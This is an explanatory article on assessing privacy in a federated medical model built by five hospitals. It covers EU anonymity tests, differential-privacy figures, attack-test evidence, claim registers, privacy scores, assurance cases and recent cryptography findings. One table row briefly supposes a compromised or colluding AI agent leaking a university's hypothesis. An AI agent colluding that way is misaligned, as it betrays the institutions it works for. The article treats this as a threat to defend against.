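An authority has to consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It has to take into account the cost and time involved, the other information an attacker could get, and the technology available and how it is developing. The Board also wants authorities to consider direct access to the model. A filter on the hospitals' query interface might stop an outside doctor, but not the five hospitals or the server's operator, who all have the parameters.

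The test applies to every person, so a low average attack success rate isn't enough if a few unusual patients are badly exposed. Some models fail the test because of what they are built to do, such as imitate a particular person's voice.

### Documents and attack tests

The Board gives authorities a list of evidence to look for, which it describes as neither compulsory nor complete.

| Kind of evidence | What the hospitals could provide |
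|---|---|
| Choice and preparation of data | Reasons for including each field, and a list of what they removed |
| Training method | The DP proof and settings, and any steps against overfitting |
| Audits of the design | Code reviews, and an analysis of why the chosen protections should work |
| Attack tests | Results for membership inference, attribute inference, reconstruction and other known attacks, with who ran them, when and how |
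| Records of decisions | The threat model, the risk assessments and the data protection officer's advice |
| Information for others | What the hospitals told patients and outside doctors about the remaining risks |

The Board also suggests recording the ratio of training data to parameters. A model with 50 parameters trained on 100,000 records has 2,000 records per parameter. A neural network with 10 million parameters trained on the same records has 100 parameters per record, so it has much more room to memorise Ana's details. The Board sets no threshold for this ratio.

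No item on the list is decisive. The Board calls privacy-preserving methods such as differential privacy crucial to an authority's assessment, but they are neither required for a model to count as anonymous nor enough to guarantee it. The Board also accepts that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Secure aggregation would also belong in the file as a safeguard during training, but it can't show that the finished model is anonymous.

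The hospitals' documents have to convince the authority that they took effective measures. If they don't, the authority can conclude that the hospitals have breached their duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any records. The hospitals would also need to satisfy the GDPR's stricter rules on health data, which the Opinion doesn't analyse.

National authorities must take "utmost account" of the Opinion, but each investigates its own cases. They had no common position when Ireland made its request, and the Board has not set a numerical threshold for "insignificant". Two authorities could therefore reach different conclusions from the same file. Authorities may also reasonably demand tougher tests for a public model than for one that only a hospital's staff can use.

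### Has the definition of personal data changed?

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to EU digital law, would change the definition of personal data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) calls the proposed definition "entity-relative" because the same data could be personal for one organisation and not for another. The hospitals' model might then be personal data for the hospitals, which have the patients' files, but not for a company that has only the model.

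The proposal also envisaged the Commission setting technical criteria for applying the definition through an implementing act, a detailed rule it adopts under an existing law. These criteria might eventually have included numerical thresholds for privacy risk.

The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the new definition. They warned that it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data and conflict with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that they also objected to letting the Commission decide by implementing act when pseudonymised data (data with names and similar details replaced by codes) stop being personal.

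Member governments were sceptical too. In *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a Council working paper, France and Poland welcomed the removal of the new definition from the draft. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the governments had agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. The position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In July, Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, who was drafting the European Parliament's position, had also said the definition should stay as it is.

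The GDPR amendments were still only planned in mid-November, according to Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026). The Commission's definition now looks unlikely to survive, but the negotiations could still change how the law treats pseudonymised records.

### No conversion from ε to "anonymous"

NIST's guidelines and the European test can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A reviewer using the guidelines would give no weight to an ε above 3,000. But DP-SGD with such an ε still protected even the most exposed records well in Aerni and colleagues' tests, and a European authority could count that as evidence of anonymity. The hospitals could also have a correct proof of record-level ε = 2 and still fail the European test because of one patient with twelve admissions.

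This is possible because the two approaches assume different attackers. The DP proof covers an attacker who knows every record except one, however unlikely that is. The European test considers only what people might reasonably do, but it includes any outside information they could obtain. Its result can also change as attacks improve, while ε stays the same.

Neither ε nor a measured TPR is enough to reach a legal conclusion, because the risk also depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. Suppose the attacker has a list of names and runs an attack with an FPR of 1 percent. Under the hospitals' Gaussian curve, a "member" answer is right at most about 3 percent of the time if one person in 100 on the list is in the training data, but up to 75 percent of the time if half of them are. An authority would have to find out which list an attacker could realistically get, then decide whether the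 resulting risk is insignificant. Neither the Board nor NIST says how low the risk must be to count as insignificant.

Regulators could adopt a presumption, for example that a model with a patient-level ε of 1 or less is anonymous unless someone shows otherwise. This would give hospitals more certainty and make authorities more consistent. But the rule would also have to specify δ, the attacker's access, how to treat other releases from the same data, and what evidence is needed that the software works. It would then cover most of NIST's differential privacy pyramid.

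## Can the results be put in one statement or one score?

A reviewer who sees only ε = 2 can't tell whose data the hospitals protect, or from whom. The figure describes the protection of one record against the server's operator. Against someone at another participating hospital, ε is 2.3, and for a patient with five records it is 10. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a standard form for privacy claims that would show such differences.

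### Six parts of a claim

Each claim in their form has six parts:

1. Asset: what the claim protects, such as one patient record.
2. Observer: whom it protects the asset from.
3. Channel: what the observer can see, such as gradients, model outputs or timing.
4. Permitted disclosure: what the observer may learn.
5. Guarantee: the limit on anything further, such as a value of ε.
6. Evidence: the proof, test result or attestation report that supports the guarantee.

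Kotevska and colleagues say that people most often leave the fourth part unstated. Without it, nobody can tell a leak from an intended result. The hospitals train their model to reveal which kinds of patients return, so a tester could not check a promise to "keep the data private", but could check a promise that the server's operator learns only the noisy totals.

### Seven claims in a research consortium

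The team filled in a register of seven claims for an invented consortium. In it, a national laboratory, a university, a hospital and an industrial company train a model together, then use AI agents to plan experiments.

| Claim | Asset | Observer | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The hospital's stored patient records | Operator of the computing facility, other users of it | Access control, encryption and a TEE |
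| C2 | The hospital's update | Aggregation server | Secure aggregation |
| C3 | Whether the hospital took part in a given period | Users of the released model, working with curious partners | None yet; institution-level DP is the target |
| C4 | The company's chemical formulations | Anyone who queries the model | Rules on what may flow where, and attack tests before release |
| C5 | The university's hypothesis | A compromised or colluding agent | Simplified messages and a filter, tested but not proved |
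| C6 | The working rhythm of an instrument, which hints at the research strategy | Other users of the same computer | Constant timing, often missing |
| C7 | The full history of the work | Outside reviewers | Selective disclosure and a zero-knowledge proof |

C1, C2 and C4 could all hold while C3 fails. For example, if rounds take longer when the hospital takes part, a partner could detect its participation by timing them, and a user of the model could notice that it has learned about a rare disease. Together they might work out that in March the hospital contributed data on patients with that disease, even though the server never saw the hospital's update and the model passed its release tests.

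The timing channel exists in practice, because communication time depends on how many participants take part. On one of the world's fastest supercomputers, with up to 96 participants, the average communication time per round rose from about 33 to 275 seconds as participants joined. The updates stayed the same size, so the extra time came from waiting. An observer could identify the hospital only if its delay were also recognisable, and Kotevska and colleagues acknowledge that they have not carried out such an attack.

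The team also conjectured four conditions under which C2, C4 and C5 would hold together:

- No observer sees more than one of the three channels, or someone analyses everything that observer sees.
- The consortium limits what timing and the number of participants reveal, or includes them in its release tests.
- Agents receive no more than the released model already permits.
- The three mechanisms share no random numbers or identifiers.

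The team's own consortium doesn't meet the second condition. The simple rule depends mostly on the first. An observer with one channel has nothing to combine, and for an observer with several, the first condition requires the joint analysis that the rule was supposed to replace.

This proposal has been tried on an invented scenario, but no consortium has yet reported using the register, and a well-written claim doesn't prove that the software meets it. Still, the team reports that the exercise found the threat behind C3, which LINDDUN, an established checklist, misses because it has no category for an institution's participation. LINDDUN does find the threats behind C1 and C2 in this scenario.

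### When one observer sees several channels

The team defines participation privacy much as DP defines privacy for a record. Whatever an observer sees may be at most e^ε times as likely if the hospital took part as if it didn't. The team notes that a guarantee of ε for each channel doesn't give a guarantee for all the channels together unless they are independent, given the assumed distribution of the data.

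This remark needs two corrections. First, the channels must also be independent once the secret is fixed. In the earlier example of a coin used twice, the two messages are independent if Ana is equally likely to drink or not, but together they reveal whether she drinks.

Even with the right kind of independence, the values of ε add, as they do for two DP procedures. Suppose each channel has ε = 1 and gives the right answer 73 percent of the time, the most that ε = 1 allows at even odds. When both channels indicate that the hospital took part, they are right 88 percent of the time, the limit for ε = 2. A reviewer who saw ε = 1 in both rows and reported ε = 1 for the observer would understate the risk.

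Kotevska and colleagues worry that the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of channels. An observer with ten channels has 1,013 combinations of two or more. For guarantees like DP, however, the reviewer only needs to check the full set, because a limit on everything an observer sees also limits every part of it.

The team claims completeness only for the observers and channels that a register names.

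### The hospitals' register

The five hospitals could start with these entries. TPR is the highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent, calculated from the Gaussian curve.

| Claim | Asset | Observer | Channel | Permitted disclosure | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | One patient record | Server's operator | Totals and models from every round | Noisy totals | ε = 2, δ = 10^-6; TPR 3.0% | DP and aggregation proofs; audit with a lower bound of 0.9 |
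| H2 | One patient record | Another hospital | The same, minus its own noise | Noisy totals | ε = 2.3; TPR 3.4% | The DP proof, recalculated with a fifth less noise variance |
| H3 | All five records of one patient | Server's operator | As for H1 | Noisy totals | μ = 2.25; TPR 47% | The curve, and each hospital's own count of records |
| H4 | One patient record | Server's operator | Running time and memory use | Nothing | **Empty: residual risk** | **Empty: residual risk** |
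| H5 | A new patient's details | Company hosting the interface | What doctors type in | Nothing beyond running the service | **No technical limit: residual risk** | A signed contract |

The first three rows use the same measure, so Ana can compare them. The evidence for H3 doesn't cover patients treated at more than one hospital.

H1 and H4 concern the same observer, and H4 has no guarantee, so the hospitals can't tell Ana that the operator's attack has a TPR of at most 3 percent. They can say that an attack using only the totals and models has a TPR of at most 3 percent for a patient with one record and at most 47 percent for a patient with five. They can also say that nothing yet limits what the operator could learn by timing the program, and that only a contract protects what doctors type in.

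That single statement about the system combines all three kinds of assessment. But it is several sentences long, and a purchasing department comparing dozens of products would prefer a number.

### Points for privacy

*Prismo* (Njungle, Jahns and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that gives software frameworks for private machine learning a single score. It covers 74 frameworks and awards each up to one point on each of six factors. One factor is protection against the participants. A framework earns 1.00 if it protects against participants who cheat, 0.75 if it protects only against those who follow the rules but are curious, and 0.50 if it needs a trusted third party to do even that. The other factors are whether the framework protects both data and model, its published accuracy, its accuracy in the team's own tests, whether it supports both training and use, and whether its code is open.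 The user gives each factor a weight, 0.5 by default, and the tool adds up the weighted points.

The best argument for such scores is that buyers have to choose a framework. A hospital's purchasing team can't read 74 papers, and many of the frameworks are research code that is hard to install. Prismo tried to run the frameworks and reproduce their results, which is useful in itself. Explicit weights also let buyers who disagree see why.

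The rankings are sensitive to the weights and point values, though. In one example with three imaginary frameworks, the third wins under the default weights, but the second wins by 1.75 to 1.74 when a user cares more about security and accuracy and less about open code. The example gives curious-participant security 0.50 points, not the 0.75 in Prismo's own table. With 0.75, the third framework would still win under the user's weights, by 1.94 to 1.75.

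A more serious problem is that none of the six factors is an ε or an attack success rate. Suppose the hospitals are choosing between two systems. System A trains without noise, and System B adds enough noise for ε = 2, which lowers its accuracy.

| Factor | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers covered | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Protection of data and model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Published accuracy, relative to the best | 1.00 | 0.875 |
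| Accuracy in Prismo's tests, relative to the best | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Training and use | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open code | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | **5.75** | **5.75** |
| TPR for the most exposed records at an FPR of 0.1% | Up to 100% | At most 0.4% |

The two systems get the same Prismo score, although System A could expose unusual patients completely, as the undefended image classifiers of Aerni and colleagues did. System B lost a quarter of a point because its noise reduced accuracy, and it made up the difference only through its stronger protocol. If both systems had the same protocol, B could not score higher than A under any choice of weights, because Prismo deducts points for the accuracy lost to noise but gives none for the privacy that the noise provides.

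One of Prismo's real comparisons also ends in a tie. PyHENet, which computes on encrypted data, and PySyft, a federated learning framework, both score 2.95 for a user who wants the best all-round security and privacy. The hospitals can't tell from the score what each would reveal to the server's operator.

### Scoring by the weakest claim

Adding ε as a seventh factor would break the tie, but open code and high accuracy could still offset a bad leak. A stricter rule scores a system by its weakest claim.

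This rule, applied to H1, H2 and H3, gives the hospitals a score of 47 percent, the limit for a patient with five records. If they kept only one record per patient, the score would improve to 3.4 percent. The rule shows the hospitals which patients are at greatest risk, which a sum of points would not have shown.

If the score includes H4 and H5, the hospitals get the worst possible score, because an empty cell counts as no limit. Most real systems would get the same score, since few have a proved limit on side-channel leakage. If the hospitals found a way to protect new patients' details but not the running time, their score wouldn't change.

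Under this rule, the hospitals could also raise their score by deleting H4, and a consortium that had never thought about timing would score higher than one that had. Scores are comparable only if everyone must fill in the same rows. The system can also be much weaker than its weakest single claim, because two channels that each have ε = 0 can together reveal everything.

### Adding up the chances of failure

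Another rule adds the probabilities that individual protections fail. It rests on the inequality

Pr[at least one fails] ≤ Pr[first fails] + Pr[second fails] + …

which holds whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose that over a year there is a 3 percent chance that the noise code has a serious bug, a 1 percent chance that someone breaks the masks, and a 5 percent chance that the hosting company's protections fail. The chance of at least one failure is then at most 9 percent. It could be as low as 5 percent if the smaller risks arise only when the largest does.

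This is better than multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent. But all three probabilities are invented, and the hospitals would have little basis for better ones. Their δ of 10^-6, roughly the chance that the ε limit fails, is mathematically proven but would add only 0.0001 percentage points, so nearly all of the total would come from guesses.

The sum also treats all failures as equally bad, although one might expose a single record and another the whole database. It counts only broken guarantees, so it leaves out disclosures that the guarantees allow. Even if H3 holds, an attacker could find 47 percent of the patients it covers.

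Kotevska and colleagues argue that reviewers shouldn't combine the evidence into one score, because a proof and an attack test justify different kinds of confidence. That is right when the hospitals are making a promise to patients. To draw up a shortlist, however, they could make privacy a requirement instead of weighing it against other factors. For example, they could reject any system without a proved limit of 10 percent or less for the patient with the most records, then rank the rest by accuracy, price and ease of use. Prismo already lets users filter by the type of attacker, so it would mainly need to add ε and the privacy unit to its data.

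### An argument instead of a number

To show that a railway or an aircraft is safe, engineers often write an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each. Goal-structuring notation is a common way to draw one. Kotevska and colleagues point out that these notations organise the evidence but don't specify what a privacy claim must contain, so the six-part form could supply the claims.

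The hospitals' main claim might be that the server's operator can achieve a TPR of at most 3 percent, at an FPR of 1 percent, for a patient with one record. It needs four supporting claims:

1. The protocol reveals only the noisy totals. The evidence is its security proof, which assumes that nobody can work out the masks.
2. The totals satisfy ε = 2. The evidence is the privacy accountant's calculation, which assumes that all five hospitals add their noise.
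3. The software does what both proofs assume. The evidence is a code review and an audit that found no violation.
4. Nothing else about the records reaches the operator. There is no evidence for this.

A points system might give the hospitals three out of four, but in an assurance case the main claim fails because it needs all four. An assurance case also shows weaknesses that are hard to see in a table, such as several claims depending on a single software package that both creates the masks and adds the noise.

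An assurance case takes expert time to write and more to criticise, and a reviewer who wants to approve the system can miss weak evidence when the argument is fluent. A buyer also cannot rank 74 assurance cases. The method is better suited to the hospitals' own system than to a purchasing decision.

### Why entries need expiry dates

Whichever form the hospitals choose, its contents will go out of date. Kotevska and colleagues recommend tying each claim to a version of the system and a period of validity. Some changes have effects that the hospitals can calculate in advance:

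| Event | Claim | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| The hospitals train a second model on the same records | H1 | Rises from 3.0% to 4.6% |
| One hospital drops out before adding its noise | H1 | Rises from 3.0% to 3.4% |
| A patient with five records gains a sixth, and the hospitals train a new model on all six | H3 | Rises from 47% to at least 65% |
| Someone breaks the masks | H1 | Rises from 3.0% to 9.3% |

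Other events can invalidate the evidence without changing any of the numbers. Suppose the hosting company had moved the interface into a TEE on one of AMD's Milan processors, and the hospitals had entered its attestation report under H5. After Shen and Qin's attack on those chips, the report would no longer prove which code was running.

The hospitals know when they retrain, but they may not hear about a new attack. They therefore need a fixed review date as well as a list of events that trigger a review.

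### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, for some of the problems behind lattice-based encryption. Many lattice schemes build their grids from algebraic structures called rings for speed, and the algorithm exploits that structure. For a fixed number of rings, it takes about n^(c × log n) steps, where n is the ring's size, called its degree, and c is a constant.

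That grows far more slowly than an exponential. If an attack takes 2^(cn) steps, quadrupling n from 4,096 to 16,384 multiplies the exponent by 4. The new algorithm's exponent grows with the square of log n, so the same change multiplies it by only about 1.4. Larger rings therefore add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

The US standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, use rings of this type. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that standardised lattice schemes have degrees of only 256 to 1,024, whereas the attack is worthwhile only at extremely large degrees. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need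 far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks would take far less computation, though still an impossible amount.

CIRG expects the attack to improve and recommends systems in which engineers can quickly replace the encryption. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic has become somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, and it urged organisations to move to them faster.

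A register would need to record whether the attack affects any aggregation system in use. Google's one-message system for SafetyCore uses lattice-based encryption, but Gascón and Raykova's announcement doesn't give its ring sizes. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Google design of the same kind, which uses the type of ring that the attack exploits, with degrees from 2,048 to 16,384.

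Those rings are larger than the standards', and the algorithm's advantage grows with the degree, so CIRG's estimate may not apply to them. But the attack needs a large quantum computer, and no published work shows that Google's system is exposed. An entry for the system should stay in force, with a note that the computing resources the attack would need at its actual ring sizes have yet to be calculated.

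### The masks may be the more urgent problem

The hospitals can do secure aggregation without lattices. In the common design, each pair of participants creates its masks with a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In the elliptic-curve version, which *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) describes, each hospital picks a secret number and publishes a matching point on a curve. Each hospital in a pair combines its own secret number with the other's point, and both get the same shared secret, from which they derive the mask. The server's operator sees only the points. Working back from a point to its secret number is supposed to be infeasible, although *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) notes that a large quantum computer could do it.

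On 2 December, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies didn't publish the discoveries and, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency still told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

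Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the methods the NSA wants operators to find and remove with those it still accepts as a stopgap. He concluded that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought, and that an ordinary computer, not a quantum one, can carry out the attack. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred this from the advisory's wording, but he is changing his own systems because of it.

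Not every aggregation service depends on such masks. Divvi Up's *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* describes a service that splits each value into two secret shares, which doesn't require elliptic-curve or lattice cryptography. Its operators would still have to check the encryption used to send the shares.

If their masks come from a 256-bit curve, the hospitals should mark the evidence for H1 as doubtful without waiting for details. An operator who could compute the masks would see each hospital's update separately, which would raise the ε for Ana's record from 2 to about 4.9, as if the other four hospitals had colluded. The operator could also compare the hospitals, and no ε limits what that would reveal about each hospital's patients as a group.

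The hospitals can protect future rounds with a hybrid key exchange, which combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM so that an attacker has to break both. They can't protect past rounds, because the operator may have kept the masked updates. For the model they have already trained, they should therefore publish both figures, ε = 2 if the masks stay secure and ε = 4.9 if an attacker breaks them.
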